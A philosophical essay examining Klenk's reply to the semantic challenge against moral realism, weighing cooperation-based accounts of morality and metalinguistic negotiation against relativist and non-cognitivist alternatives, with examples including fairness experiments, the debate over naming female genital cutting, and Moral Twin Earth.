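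In Newswise's *People change their moral values to benefit themselves over others* (2014), the researchers explain this limit by saying that people want to benefit themselves but also want to persuade others that they are morally right to do so. DeScioli came to the subject because he doubted that moral condemnation is for cooperation at all, and he began to study how people choose sides in other people's disputes. On this approach, Rosa and Tom might be addressing their arguments to bystanders whose support they need. They would then have a reason to appeal to a principle that bystanders could accept, even if they shared no goal with each other.

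The experiment is a limited test of the combined view. The Typist decided alone, so the pairs never had to reach agreement, and we don't know how often they would have failed. It also isn't clear that the participants disagreed about how to use a word. Someone who called the equal split fairer before learning their role, and less fair a few minutes later, probably didn't give the word a new meaning in that time. More likely, they kept the same idea of fairness and applied it in whichever way suited them. Plunkett and Sundell could answer that people can promote a new standard for a word as quickly as their needs change, as Oscar might with "spicy" if he had to cook for a child, and the ratings fit that explanation too.

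### People who switch principles, and people who don't

Other experiments have found the same flexibility, though not in everyone. *Egocentric Fairness Perception* used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. The players had contributed different amounts to the sum. Those who cared mainly about their own payoff mostly offered equal shares when they had contributed little, and shares in proportion to contribution when they had contributed a lot. People who cared more about others were less flexible. The researchers call this comparison exploratory because they had too few participants to be confident in it.

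In a more recent experiment, *Competing fairness ideals underlie wealth inequality across decision contexts* identifies a group of "Moral Opportunists" among players who began with different amounts of money. They always followed one of two rules that reduce inequality, whichever cost them less. One rule equalises the players' total wealth, and the other divides equally only the money on the table. If one player has 10, the other has 6, and there are 4 more to divide, the first rule gives all 4 to the poorer player and the second gives each player 2. An opportunist can defend either rule as egalitarian, and will tend to favour the first when poor and the second when rich.

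*When Fairness Is Not Enough* found a weaker effect when richer and poorer players said what each should contribute to a common fund. Among the poorer players, 23 per cent asked proportionally more of the rich, compared with 7 per cent of the richer players. Among the richer players, 32 per cent asked proportionally less of the rich, compared with 15 per cent of the poorer players. Self-interest would predict both differences. But about six in ten of both groups favoured the same rule, that everyone contribute the same proportion, although their interests differed. The study also detected no significant effect of wealth on the average contribution that people called fair.

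Removing self-interest wouldn't necessarily produce agreement either. Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, considers people whose ideals of fairness differ. Some care most about equality and others about efficiency, meaning the largest total. Given a choice between dividing a sum 2 and 2 or 5 and 1, two selfish people who stood to receive the 5 would both choose 5 and 1, whatever their ideals. If they reflected on what was right, the one who valued equality might switch to 2 and 2, while the one who valued efficiency would stay with 5 and 1. Kurschilgen therefore predicts that reflection will make people's choices less selfish but more polarised. If that is correct, we shouldn't expect people to converge on a shared goal just because they are sincere.

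### Curry's reply, and its cost to Klenk

Smith and Kurzban cited the experiment with Typists and Checkers, which Kurzban co-authored, against Curry's theory. They argued that if morality is for cooperation, people should favour rules that benefit everyone, but people instead favour rules that benefit themselves. As an example from outside the laboratory, they noted that people who invest heavily in a single relationship are more likely than promiscuous people to oppose recreational drugs, perhaps because they associate drugs with promiscuity and fear losing their partner.

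Curry and colleagues agree that morals are self-serving, but reply that their theory predicts this. They think people evolved to cooperate because each person gained by it. So when several cooperative equilibria are available, the theory predicts that each person will prefer the one that benefits them most.

This is a good answer to the experiment. Both rules for dividing the money are cooperative, since each leaves both partners better off than if they had earned nothing, so neither the Typist nor the Checker was rejecting cooperation by preferring one of them. The answer is less convincing about drugs, where it isn't obvious what the two sides would be cooperating on.

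The reply is a problem for Klenk, who uses the same theory to support the opposite expectation. According to Curry and colleagues, people who share the goal of cooperating will still favour different equilibria when their interests differ. If moral words help decide which equilibrium people end up in, the two hypotheses together predict many disagreements about ends.

Klenk could keep a narrower version of his prediction. Some of Curry's seven problems involve little conflict of interest. Neighbours who only need to fish in the same place should agree about ends and argue, if at all, about which signal will get everyone to the river on time. But when people dispute how to divide goods, defer to superiors or respect property, each possible rule favours some of them over others. Even the farmers who exchanged help at harvest had opposed interests in what counted as "cheating", because the one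 who sent her teenage son gained from a loose definition and her neighbour from a strict one. So the theory suggests that disagreements about effects will be common where the available rules benefit everyone about equally, and disagreements about ends will be common elsewhere. Researchers could test this more easily than Klenk's general claim, because they can estimate who gains from a rule before they listen to the argument.

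Some disagreements about ends have little to do with anyone's interests. David Wong gives an example from ancient China in his comment on Curry and colleagues' paper. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian philosopher Xunzi said that a son should follow righteousness over his father when the two conflict. Neither man was protecting his own interests. Both valued family and public justice, but they ranked them differently.

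Wong suspects that they can't settle their argument by asking which ranking makes cooperation work better, because the concept of cooperation is too broad and indeterminate. A society of loyal sons and a society of law-abiding sons might both be stable, with different strengths. If Wong is right, even people who sincerely ask how best to cooperate may find no single answer until they decide what kind of cooperation they want.

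### "Cutting", "mutilation" or "circumcision"

Some families in parts of Africa, the Middle East and Asia have part of a girl's external genitals cut or removed for non-medical reasons, and the dispute over what to call this practice contains both kinds of disagreement. The procedure ranges from a small nick to removing the outer parts and almost closing the vaginal opening. UNICEF estimated in 2024 that more than 230 million living girls and women had undergone it.

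"Female circumcision" is the older English term, and it resembles usage in many of the communities concerned, where one word often covers the procedures for both boys and girls. A common Arabic name for it in Egypt and Sudan means "purification". From the 1970s, campaigners against the practice increasingly used "female genital mutilation" instead, to avoid the comparison with male circumcision and to stress the harm. The Inter-African Committee, a network of African campaigners, adopted the new term in 1990, and the World Health Organization recommended it to the rest of the United Nations the following year.

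The term "female genital cutting" spread in the 1990s among researchers and among organisations that worked directly with families. The Senegal-based organisation Tostan avoids "mutilation" because parents who believe they are doing right by their daughters are unlikely to listen to someone who accuses them of mutilation. In 2005 the Inter-African Committee objected that milder terms trivialise what happens to the girls. For some years UNICEF wrote "female genital mutilation/cutting", which kept the stronger word for policy and offered a less judgmental one for use with communities.

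This argument among campaigners fits Klenk's prediction very well. They all want the practice to end but disagree about which word will help end it. Some fear that "mutilation" will make parents defensive, and others fear that "cutting" will make governments complacent. Both fears could be justified, since parents and governments are different audiences.

Keane's work helps explain what campaigners can achieve with a new word. He argues that people normally deal with each other on assumptions they never state. These come into the open when someone has to account for their conduct, and a political movement can deliberately cause this by getting people to see a familiar practice under a new description. A mother who has her daughter "circumcised" is doing what mothers around her do, and nobody asks her why. If people start to call it "mutilation", she has to explain herself. Klenk cites such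 movements as evidence that people are very sensitive to the effects of language. That seems right, but a defender of the practice who resists the new word is just as sensitive to its effects, and wants to prevent them.

Fuambai Ahmadu, a Sierra Leonean American anthropologist, is one such defender. As an adult, she chose to go through her ethnic group's initiation for women, which included the procedure. She rejects the word "mutilation" and describes the initiation as part of an institution that women run and value. She and her opponents can agree that the word shames women who have been through the procedure and strengthens the case for banning it, and still disagree about whether a ban would be good. Part of their dispute is factual, because Ahmadu also thinks that campaigners exaggerate the damage to health and sexual pleasure. But that part is about the harm the practice does, and only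 a disagreement about what the word will do is a disagreement about effects in Klenk's sense.

Many parents do share a more general goal with the campaigners. They want their daughters to be healthy, respected and able to marry. In 1996 the political scientist Gerry Mackie proposed that such families are stuck in a bad equilibrium. Each has its daughters cut because the others do, and an uncut girl would struggle to find a husband. No family can safely stop alone, but they could all stop together. Groups of villages in Senegal have publicly pledged to do this since the late 1990s, many of them after working with Tostan. If Mackie is right about these families, they want much the same for their daughters as the campaigners do, and they need assurance that their neighbours will stop too.

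Evidence from Sudan fits Mackie's account less well. If families only wanted to match their neighbours, one would expect nearly all families in some communities to have their daughters cut, and hardly any in others. In 2015 Charles Efferson and colleagues instead found that families who had their daughters cut lived alongside families who didn't, which suggests that many were acting on their own values or beliefs.

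The goals the adults share may also leave out the girl, who often has no say in a decision about her own body. Suppose a clinic could perform the smallest nick without pain or lasting harm, and a girl's chances of marriage were the same with or without it. Some parents would probably lose interest, and some opponents might stop objecting. But other parents would still want the nick as a sign that their daughter belonged to the community, and other opponents would still say that nobody may cut a child who is too young to consent. These parents and opponents would disagree about ends, even if they all wanted what was best for her.

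## What the combined view does to the semantic challenge

The campaigners who argued over the words "cutting" and "mutilation" disagreed sharply even though they wanted the same result. Klenk thinks many moral disagreements are like theirs. If so, realists can answer the semantic challenge, the objection that they can't explain disagreement between people who mean different things by a moral word.

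### Which premise Klenk rejects

In Hare's story, the missionary and the cannibals apply their words for "good" by different rules, and they plainly disagree, as Klenk accepts. He also keeps cognitivism, so both sides express beliefs when they call someone good. For the sake of argument, he grants the charity premise too, so the two sides mean different things by the word and their beliefs are compatible. But he rejects the verbal-dispute premise, that people who mean different things by a word can't disagree.

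An example from Plunkett and Sundell shows that this premise doesn't always hold. A Briton and an American work for a catering company, and the Briton says that burgers come with chips while the American says that they don't. Both are right, because the Briton means french fries and the American means what the Briton would call crisps. If they were strangers chatting about a restaurant, they would have nothing to argue about once they noticed the misunderstanding. But suppose they are writing the menu, and each knows how the other uses the word. Then they are arguing about what "chips" should refer to on the menu, and they can't both have their way.

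The realist must still explain the disagreement without appealing to a clash of attitudes, as the non-cognitivist does. Klenk tries to explain it by people's differing views about what a word will achieve. The two caterers both want customers to get the meal they expect, and they may disagree only about which wording will ensure this. On the combined view, people in moral disputes likewise want the benefits of cooperation and disagree about which use of a word will secure them.

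Klenk points out that people with a common goal can argue fiercely. For example, two climbers who both want to get down a snowy hillside safely might argue about whether to wear crampons. They feel opposed because their beliefs about crampons conflict, and nobody would conclude from their anger that they aren't expressing beliefs.

He ends his paper with a slightly different idea, that in many moral disagreements a "confusion of tongues" gets in the way of a common goal because we fail to decipher each other's moral code. This would be a poor defence of his view, because his reply works only if people still have something to argue about after they understand each other. The strangers at the restaurant are confused in this way, and their confusion disappears once they translate.

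### The missionary and the cannibals again

Hare's characters aren't confused in this way. In the passage Plunkett and Sundell quote, the cannibals know that the missionary is praising people when he uses the word. They only find it odd that he praises the meek, who collect few scalps.

Suppose the missionary settles on the island, where young men do whatever earns praise. Which men are called "good" then matters to everyone. The cannibals might think fierce warriors deter the neighbouring islands from attacking. The missionary might think each raid provokes another, and that the village would be safer if it honoured peacemakers. Both want the village to be safe, but they disagree about which use of "good" will make it safe. Klenk's reply fits this version of the story very well.

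The combined view fits Hare's own version less well. Suppose the cannibals proved that their raids did keep the village safe. If the dispute had been only about safety, the missionary should now agree to call the best scalp collectors good, but a real missionary would be appalled. He objects to what the killing does to its victims, who live on other islands and gain nothing from cooperation within the village. One could say that he wants cooperation that includes the neighbours, but the cannibals may not want that, and then the two sides disagree about ends.

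Before he had heard of the island, the missionary also disapproved of collecting scalps, but he had no opinion about the effects of a word in a language he didn't know. Most people would say that he and the cannibals already disagreed. Plunkett and Sundell can allow for this, since they count people with conflicting views as disagreeing even if they never meet. It is harder to see how two people could disagree about what a word will achieve between them when neither knows the other exists.

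The word "good" may be too basic for the linguistic reading. Plunkett and Sundell concede that Hare's argument may therefore have some force, if "good" in his story means good without qualification rather than *morally* good.

They add that this concession gives Hare very little. Philosophers disagree about which evaluative words are basic, since some explain "rational" in terms of "good" and others do the reverse. Whichever words are basic, a conclusion about them wouldn't apply to "torture", "cruel" or "moral obligation". So the linguistic reading is weakest for the word in the challenge's original example and stronger for more specific moral words.

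Klenk could fairly answer that no such cannibals exist. He limits his claim to actual disagreements because the challenge is an inference to the best explanation, and he thinks such an inference is stronger when it explains things that really happen.

### Two meanings of "practical disagreement"

Klenk says that people in moral disputes may have a "practical disagreement", and another of his examples is an argument about how to cook a steak at a garden party. This argument can take two forms. Maya and Leo both want the steak pink in the middle, but Maya thinks it needs two more minutes and Leo thinks that would ruin it. Their beliefs conflict, and a thermometer would settle the matter. Nina and Paul both know what two more minutes will do, but Nina wants the steak pink and Paul wants it well done. They have conflicting plans for the same steak, and no fact about cooking will resolve the conflict.

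If moral disputes are like Maya and Leo's, people have conflicting beliefs about what effects a word will have, and a realist can explain why they feel opposed without appealing to non-cognitivism. If moral disputes are instead like Nina and Paul's, people have conflicting plans, which is what many non-cognitivists think a moral disagreement is. Rosa and Tom's dispute was like Nina and Paul's, because they both wanted to be paid but preferred different ways of dividing the money.

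A realist can mention conflicting plans without holding that moral sentences express them, so a dispute like Nina and Paul's doesn't refute realism. But this reply doesn't answer Tersman's complaint that the realist's moral beliefs don't help to explain the disagreement.

More surprisingly, the same complaint applies to disputes like Maya and Leo's. Suppose two campaigners disagree about whether the word "mutilation" will persuade parents. Their conflicting beliefs are about parents, and someone who thought there were no moral facts could hold either of them. The campaigners' moral beliefs about what is wrong with the practice don't explain why they are at odds.

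Realists originally hoped to explain moral disagreement as a conflict between *moral* beliefs, but Klenk explains it as a conflict between beliefs of another sort. He seems to accept this, since he says only that his explanation "does not favour either cognitivism or non-cognitivism". At best, then, cognitivism and non-cognitivism explain moral disagreement equally well.

### When a moral disagreement lies behind the words

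Klenk himself raises the objection that an argument over a word may also be a symptom of a moral disagreement. He admits that "the pendulum of explanatory power" may then swing back towards non-cognitivism. He replies that there might be a further moral disagreement, but there needn't be. We don't know whether people would still disagree after settling the linguistic question, so he thinks it is premature to hold the objection against realism. He even suggests that realists could require their opponents to show that a disagreement isn't linguistic.

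This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks there is a moral conflict behind every argument about a word, since there needn't be one behind the campaigners' argument. But sometimes we know that there is one. Fuambai Ahmadu and her opponents would still disagree about whether to ban the procedure even if they agreed on a name for it. Similarly, if one person thinks interrogators may waterboard a prisoner to save lives and another thinks they never may, they would still disagree after settling on a use of "torture".

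The caterers' case shows that the verbal-dispute premise is false as a general claim, which is enough to remove the contradiction between the four premises. But the challenger can fall back on a narrower premise, about disputes in which people agree on what each use of the word would bring about and so have no question about means left to argue over. If even one such dispute is a moral disagreement between people who apply the word by different rules, the realist has to explain it in some other way. So it isn't enough for Klenk to show that *some* moral disagreements are linguistic, and he says he doesn't claim to have dissolved the challenge.

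In a footnote, Klenk considers whether a good reply would have to preserve the disagreement as a *moral* one. He is suspicious of this requirement because he doubts that non-cognitivists can meet it either. He doesn't develop the point, but he may mean that if Jane only wants people to stop eating meat and Eric only wants to go on eating it, their disagreement looks no more moral than Nina and Paul's. Non-cognitivists usually answer that a moral attitude differs from other preferences because it includes, for example, a readiness to feel guilty or to blame other people.

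### Moral truths without a common subject

Suppose the reply succeeds, and people in a moral dispute can each speak truly in their own sense of the disputed word. The realist can still say there are moral truths and that they don't depend on anyone's opinion. Whether an act causes needless suffering, for instance, isn't a matter of opinion. But realists usually also want to say, for example, that the ancient Greeks who approved of slavery were mistaken.

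If the Greeks applied their word for "wrong" by rules that slavery didn't break, then by the charity premise their word stood for a property that slavery didn't have. In that case, a Greek who said that slavery wasn't wrong was telling the truth, and so is a modern critic who says that it was, because they are talking about different properties. The critic can still condemn slavery in Greece, but can't say that the Greek had a false belief about whether it was wrong, since the Greek had no belief about the property that the critic calls wrongness.

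Realists could recover a common subject by adopting Rast's proposal that speakers share a core meaning and disagree about what it really picks out. The Greek and the critic would then have conflicting beliefs about the same thing. But a realist who says this has given up the charity premise and so no longer needs Klenk's reply.

Alternatively, realists could say that the common subject is which concept people should live by. Plunkett and Sundell note that their account is compatible with fundamental normative facts about which concepts one should use. If there are such facts, the Greek may have been mistaken in living by a worse concept. This preserves much of what realists care about, but it requires the Greek and the critic to mean the same thing by "should", so the realist has to make an exception to the charity premise for at least one word.

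### Moral Twin Earth

Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth raises a similar problem for naturalist realists, who hold that moral facts are natural facts, of the kind that science can investigate. The thought experiment adapts one by Hilary Putnam about a planet exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid people there call "water" isn't H₂O. Most philosophers agree that "water" refers to different liquids on the two planets. So if someone from Earth says that water is H₂O and someone from the other planet says that it isn't, they don't disagree.

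Moral Twin Earth has ordinary water but different morals. Kavetski (2025), in *Desacordo moral, negociações metalinguísticas e o argumento da Terra Gêmea Moral*, describes what its people have in common with us. They use "right" to judge acts, people and institutions, and to reason about well-being. They are disposed to do what they call right, they give it special weight in their decisions, and they feel guilt or shame when they fall short. But the two planets have settled on different moral theories, so on Boyd's account "right" refers to a different property on each. Horgan and Timmons argue roughly as follows:

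1. If this kind of naturalist realism is true, "right" means different things on the two planets.
2. If "right" means different things, then someone from Earth who calls a lie right and someone from Moral Twin Earth who denies it don't have a genuine moral disagreement.
3. They do have a genuine moral disagreement.
4. So this kind of naturalist realism is false.

The argument depends on the contrast with water. Few people think that speakers on the two planets in Putnam's story disagree about water, but many think that speakers on Earth and Moral Twin Earth disagree about lying. Some realists distrust this reaction, and others have proposed different accounts of how moral words refer. Plunkett and Sundell's reading of the dispute between Bob from Earth and Chris from the twin planet gives realists another reply, because it rejects the argument's second step.

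Kavetski argues that this doesn't save naturalist realism. To people who imagine Moral Twin Earth, its inhabitants seem to disagree with us *morally*. Plunkett and Sundell explain how the two sides could disagree about the use of a word, but Kavetski thinks that disagreement is only linguistic. To show that moral disagreement doesn't require a shared meaning, Plunkett and Sundell would need a moral disagreement between people who mean different things. The same objection applies to Klenk's claim that an apparent moral disagreement is really about which tool to use.

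(Herman Cappelen has a different objection. He argues that naturalist realists can't treat moral disputes as negotiations over meaning, because they think that the world largely fixes what moral words refer to, whatever speakers decide. Kavetski rejects this. Boyd expects people to go on revising their moral theories, and they can do so for good reasons without simply choosing what their words refer to.)

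Plunkett and Sundell answer the charge that they explain the wrong disagreement by saying that people can tell Bob and Chris disagree about what to do, and that the linguistic reading preserves this. They think ordinary speakers have no intuitions about whether Bob and Chris express the conflict with shared concepts or with different concepts that compete for the same role, because the distinction is too subtle. This reply relies on Bob and Chris really disagreeing about what to do, and an earlier attempt to use that idea ran into difficulty.

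In 2002 the philosopher David Merli proposed that Earth and Moral Twin Earth have a practical disagreement. Morality, prudence and etiquette can each recommend something different, and a person must then decide which to follow. In the same way, people from the two planets would have to decide whether to do what Earth calls right or what its twin calls right. But one can retell the story about the words "what ought to be done", with different properties regulating them on each planet. To avoid this, Merli suggests that someone who says what ought to be done is endorsing certain norms rather than stating a fact. His view combines realism about "right" with non-cognitivism about "what ought to be done".

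Kavetski answers that the two planets then do share a meaning after all, the one non-cognitivists said they shared. This is a problem for the realist, who now explains the disagreement with a non-cognitivist account of the words that express it. Kavetski adds that realists usually defend their view partly by criticizing non-cognitivism, which is awkward if they also rely on it. This second objection is less damaging and isn't decisive, since someone can consistently be a realist about some words and a non-cognitivist about others.

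Klenk can avoid Merli's difficulty if the people on the two planets want the same thing. They might hope to live together in peace, for example, but disagree about whether a ban on lying would help. But the thought experiment doesn't require them to want anything from each other. Klenk's restriction to actual disagreements doesn't help either, because Horgan and Timmons use the story to find out what a theory of meaning implies, and an imaginary case is enough for that.

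### Relativists and non-cognitivists can use the same materials

Even where the reply works, people who reject realism can use it. *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (Sodoma, 2021) uses metalinguistic negotiation to defend moral relativism. Relativists hold that what morality requires depends on a system of norms, and that different communities can have conflicting systems that are in some sense on a par. They face a dilemma when two people from different communities argue about eating animals. If the two really disagree, it seems that one must be mistaken, so the systems aren't on a par. If they don't really disagree, their views seem compatible, so the systems don't conflict.

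Some relativists deny that such people disagree, and others say that they disagree but neither is at fault. Sodoma finds both answers unsatisfying, because a moral disagreement seems to give people some reason to reconsider. That reason may be weaker than the one two friends have when they calculate their equal shares of a restaurant bill and one gets $43 and the other $45, but it seems stronger than the one people have when they argue about whether licorice is tasty.

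On Sodoma's account, two people in a moral disagreement each speak truly by the norms of their own community, but they disagree about which norms the word "wrong" should refer to. One of them can still be making a mistake, because moral words have a function and one set of norms may serve it better than another. She compares this to someone baking cupcakes who applies "tasty" by a standard unsuitable for cupcakes. What they say may be true by that standard, but they are using the word badly. Two moral systems are equally valid only if they serve the function equally well, so a disagreement is a sign that someone may have gone wrong.

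Sodoma finds some support for this in experiments by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues, who asked students whether, when two people disagree about a moral case, at least one of them must be wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average answer was 4.4 when a classmate disagreed with someone from a remote warrior culture, and 3.2 when a classmate disagreed with an extraterrestrial. Answers near the midpoint fit the idea that a mistake is possible but not certain, though Sodoma acknowledges that they could also mean people have no clear view.

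Sodoma thinks her account best suits relativists such as Wong, who believe that moral systems have a common function. She doesn't reduce this function to cooperation, and she thinks people can also argue about morality to learn from each other. But if we add the hypothesis that morality is for cooperation, we get a relativist version of the combined view. On this version, the village that always fishes at the river and the village that always fishes at the lake have equally good customs, and a village where people can't settle on either has worse customs. Klenk offers the same two hypotheses to realists.

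Non-cognitivists can use them too. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard argued that someone who calls an act wrong expresses acceptance of norms that prescribe guilt for the person who did it and anger for everyone else. He thought that humans evolved the capacity to accept norms because it helped them coordinate, and that people use moral discussion to align their feelings and actions with one another's. If the farmer who sent her teenage son to help with the harvest feels no guilt and her neighbour is furious, they will probably fall out. If they come to accept the same norm, either she will apologise or he will calm down.

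Gibbard doesn't need moral facts to explain any of this. He also has less trouble with disagreements about ends, because on his view people who accept conflicting norms disagree whatever they expect a word to achieve. Plunkett and Sundell modelled their definition of disagreement on his.

| View | What Bob and Chris express when they disagree about whether a lie is right | What they disagree about | What cooperation helps to explain |
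|---|---|---|---|
| Klenk's realism | Beliefs that may both be true | Which use of "right" will best help people cooperate | Why they argue about the word |
| Sodoma's relativism, with cooperation as the function of morality | Beliefs that are each true by the speaker's own norms | Which norms "right" should refer to | Why some norms are better than others |
| Gibbard's non-cognitivism | Acceptance of conflicting norms | Which norms to live by | Why people evolved to accept norms and discuss them |

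Evidence that morality helps people cooperate, or that people argue about words for practical reasons, doesn't by itself support realism, because all three views can accommodate both hypotheses. Klenk's reply only weakens one argument against realism. To use a particular disagreement in the semantic challenge, an opponent now has to rule out that it is about the effects of using a word, which may be impossible in a case like the campaigners' argument. Non-cognitivists still have the simpler explanation of disagreements about ends and over words as basic as "good".

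This answer also has a drawback for realists. If they grant the charity premise, they can no longer say that two people who apply "wrong" by different rules hold beliefs that can't both be true. They then need to support cognitivism on other grounds, such as the trouble non-cognitivists have in explaining what "wrong" means in a sentence like "If lying is wrong, so is getting your brother to lie."

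## What kind of moral objectivity is left

Even if Klenk's reply to the semantic challenge works, realists must still answer the metaphysical argument, about whether moral facts exist, and the epistemological argument, about whether anyone knows them. Klenk doesn't try to answer either. How well his view holds up against them depends on what a realist means by calling morality objective.

"Objectivity" can mean at least three things. A question has an *independent* answer if nobody's opinion makes the answer true. It has a *single standard* if the same answer holds for everyone. The answer is *knowable* if people who inquire carefully can usually find it. A question can meet some of these conditions without meeting all three. Whether Brighton beach had an even number of pebbles on the day of the Battle of Hastings doesn't depend on anyone's opinion and has the same answer for everyone, but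 nobody will ever know it. Which side of the road to drive on is easy to find out, and drivers can't change the answer by changing their minds, but the answer is different in Britain and France.

In *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, Smyth (2021) defines a realist as someone who believes that there is one consistent set of moral truths, that nobody's attitudes make them true, and that sincere people in good conditions are very likely to discover them.

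### The other two arguments from disagreement

Mackie's metaphysical argument was that people's ways of life explain their moral codes better than the perception of objective values does. A realist who accepts morality as cooperation can reply that the two explanations may be compatible. Mackie said that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously. But they may have come to live that way because monogamy kept the peace by giving men less to fight over. If moral facts are facts about which rules make cooperation work, they can help explain both the way of life and people's approval of it.

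Smyth considers the metaphysical argument weak for another reason. Wishful thinking, ideology and self-interest have always influenced moral beliefs, so we should expect plenty of disagreement even if there are moral facts. But this answer creates a problem about knowledge, because realists' own beliefs have been open to the same influences. Most realists today think that race, sex and social class make no difference to how much a person matters, but most people in most cultures have denied this. Smyth thinks realists must explain why their own beliefs are more reliable than those of the people they disagree with, because otherwise they could be right only by luck.

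Klenk's view suggests two replies. If the parties to a dispute mean different things and each speaks truly, neither belief counts against the other, and both parties may have knowledge. But the realist who accepts this has given up the single standard. If the parties instead disagree about the effects of using a word, they lack ordinary information, and better evidence could settle the dispute.

Smyth argues that ignorance of ordinary facts will almost never explain the disagreements that ought to worry a realist. He mentions Michel Foucault's history of punishment, which describes an eighteenth-century public execution by torture. People who cheered at such events could see that the victim was in pain. Some may have had mistaken ideas about deterrence, but it is hard to believe that better statistics would have stopped them from cheering.

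### Facts that a whole society can get wrong

The case for independence is stronger. In the game of the two farmers, with a nine in ten chance of another harvest, each can expect a total of 30 if both always help, but only 10 if neither ever does. Suppose everyone in a village came to admire farmers who never help anyone, and agreed that this was the right way to live. Each farmer would still expect 20 less than if they all helped. If a rule is good because it promotes cooperation, which is the test that Curry and colleagues think people apply, then the whole village would be making a moral mistake.

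Sterelny and Fraser develop this idea into an account of moral truth. Of the sets of rules a community could adopt, some would come close to producing as much from cooperation as it could hope for, and would share the gains well enough for the arrangement to last. On their account, a moral rule is true if it belongs to one of these sets. People can investigate which rules work this way, as they can investigate other matters. Elinor Ostrom, for instance, identified general conditions that make it easier for groups to solve problems of collective action.

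Ordinary people can learn about cooperation too. They notice how their acts affect those they care about. If their neighbours live by other rules, they can also see whether those neighbours get help when they need it or spend their lives in feuds. Over time, communities with better rules have tended to do better than their rivals.

Sterelny and Fraser compare moral beliefs to ancient astronomy, which was wrong about nearly everything in theory but still let people navigate and tell the seasons. Beliefs about witches, by contrast, didn't serve even the witch-hunters' purposes, since burning people didn't protect crops. They expect moral beliefs to be less reliable than the astronomy, because people who reject the local morality may lose friends, which gives them a motive to share their neighbours' mistakes. Sailors had no such motive to share mistakes about the stars. Powerful people also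 influence moral opinion for their own benefit. Sterelny and Fraser suggest that moral thinking may have worked better among small bands of foragers than in the first states, where elites had more control.

This gives realists a way to begin meeting Smyth's demand. A moral belief is more trustworthy if people formed it where they could see its effects, and if nobody powerful gained from their holding it. A belief in human equality may pass this test better than a belief in the divine right of kings.

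Sterelny and Fraser think that people have come to accept "do not be cruel" partly because it is true. They conjecture that we would feel differently about cruelty if cooperation had depended on cruel punishments. This is the link between fact and belief that a realist needs, but it has the unsettling consequence that the wrongness of cruelty depends on what cooperation happens to require. They even allow that a good set of rules might let people enjoy the pain of others, if this encouraged them to punish bullies and free-riders.

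Critics doubt that facts of this kind are moral facts. Evolving Thoughts' *Morality and evolution 2* accepts that cooperation benefits social animals, but objects that this makes moral rules a means to something else, whereas people who say that murder is wrong treat the rule as an end in itself. Millum (2008), in *A Biological Alternative to Moral Explanations*, suggests that biological facts could explain what some realists want moral facts to explain. Philip Kitcher, as Sterelny describes his view, defends morality as an essential social technology rather than a way of tracking anything. Perhaps moral rules, like bridges, can be better or worse without being true. Sterelny and Fraser think humans evolved to have real moral commitments, which can explain why people treat the rules as ends but doesn't show that the rules are true in the sense people intend.

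### More than one good set of rules

Sterelny and Fraser don't expect there to be a single best set of rules. A moral realist can accept some of this variation. Rules that suit thirty foragers won't suit a city, just as the right dose of a medicine depends on the patient's weight, but there can still be one standard for judging both sets of rules. But sometimes different answers work equally well in the same circumstances, as when a village can fish at either the river or the lake. Sterelny and Fraser also mention trade-offs between how much people gain from cooperating and how they share the gains, and it isn't obvious that there is a correct way to weigh one against the other.

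David Wong builds a theory on this point in *Natural Moralities* (2006). He argues that morality functions to make cooperation possible and to help individuals live worthwhile lives. Given what human beings are like, many possible moralities would fail at this. One that left nobody responsible for bringing up children would be inadequate whatever its followers thought of it. But Wong thinks that more than one morality is adequate. One society may put duties to family and community first, while another puts individual rights first. Someone who comes to understand the other ranking well may stop feeling that their own is uniquely right, which Wong calls "moral ambivalence".

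On Wong's view, there are still independent facts about which moralities are adequate, and people can know some of them. The single standard remains only as a limit that rules out some moralities. A realist might accept that and say that a son may either protect a father who has stolen a sheep or report him. But Confucius, who thought the son should protect his father, wasn't saying that reporting him would be just as good. If Wong is right, anyone who says their ranking is the only acceptable one is claiming too much.

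Barkhausen's 2016 article, the source of Klenk's claim about what moral language is for, also raises a more serious difficulty for realists who reduce moral facts to natural ones, such as facts about cooperation. He argues that morality could have evolved differently, and that these realists can explain why our moral beliefs are reliable only by accepting repugnant moral conclusions.

Suppose people from the hills and people from the valley work in pairs, and each pair has a pot of 4 to divide but gets nothing unless their demands add up to 4. In one possible history, everyone comes to expect equal shares. In another, hill people always demand 3 and valley people demand 1. Both customs are equilibria, because anyone who alone demanded a different share would get nothing, including a valley person who demanded 2 under the second custom. Both use up the whole pot, so neither wastes any of the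 gains from cooperation. People who grew up with the second custom would probably call it fair.

A realist could say that these people are right, since their rule sustains cooperation as well as equal shares would. But then it is true, where they live, that valley people should get less. If the realist says instead that they are wrong, it looks like luck that our history led us to the truth. Sterelny and Fraser require the gains to be "appropriately distributed", but this doesn't exclude the second custom, because they tie good distribution to stability and the second custom is stable too. They could reply that in real life the valley people would resent the arrangement and eventually overthrow it. Sometimes that happens, but aristocracies and caste systems have lasted for many centuries.

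### Cartels and slaveholders

The valley people at least get something, but people can also cooperate at the expense of others who get nothing or are made worse off. Curry and colleagues responded to the bank robber example by saying that cooperation seems bad when it defeats some larger form of cooperation. This answer works well for a cartel. Suppose several firms sell a tool that costs 2 to make. Five customers would each pay up to 10 for one, and five others up to 5. Competition keeps the price at 3 until the firms secretly agree to charge 9, and the second group stops buying.

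| | Competition, price 3 | Cartel, price 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' profit | 10 | 35 |
| Customers' gain (what the tool is worth to them, less the price) | 45 | 5 |
| Total | 55 | 40 |

The firms gain 25 and their customers lose 40. Trade between firms and customers is the larger form of cooperation, and the cartel shrinks it. We can make this calculation without assuming that price-fixing is wrong, but we have to assume that a gain to a customer counts as much as a gain to a firm.

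Slavery is a harder test. Slaveholders cooperate when they return runaways and respect each other's claims to own people. The larger cooperation might be an economy in which everybody works freely. If free labour produces more in total, the criterion counts against slavery. But on this reasoning slavery would be acceptable wherever forced labour produced more. Economic historians have argued for decades about how productive slave plantations were in the American South, and few people think the morality of slavery depends on the answer.

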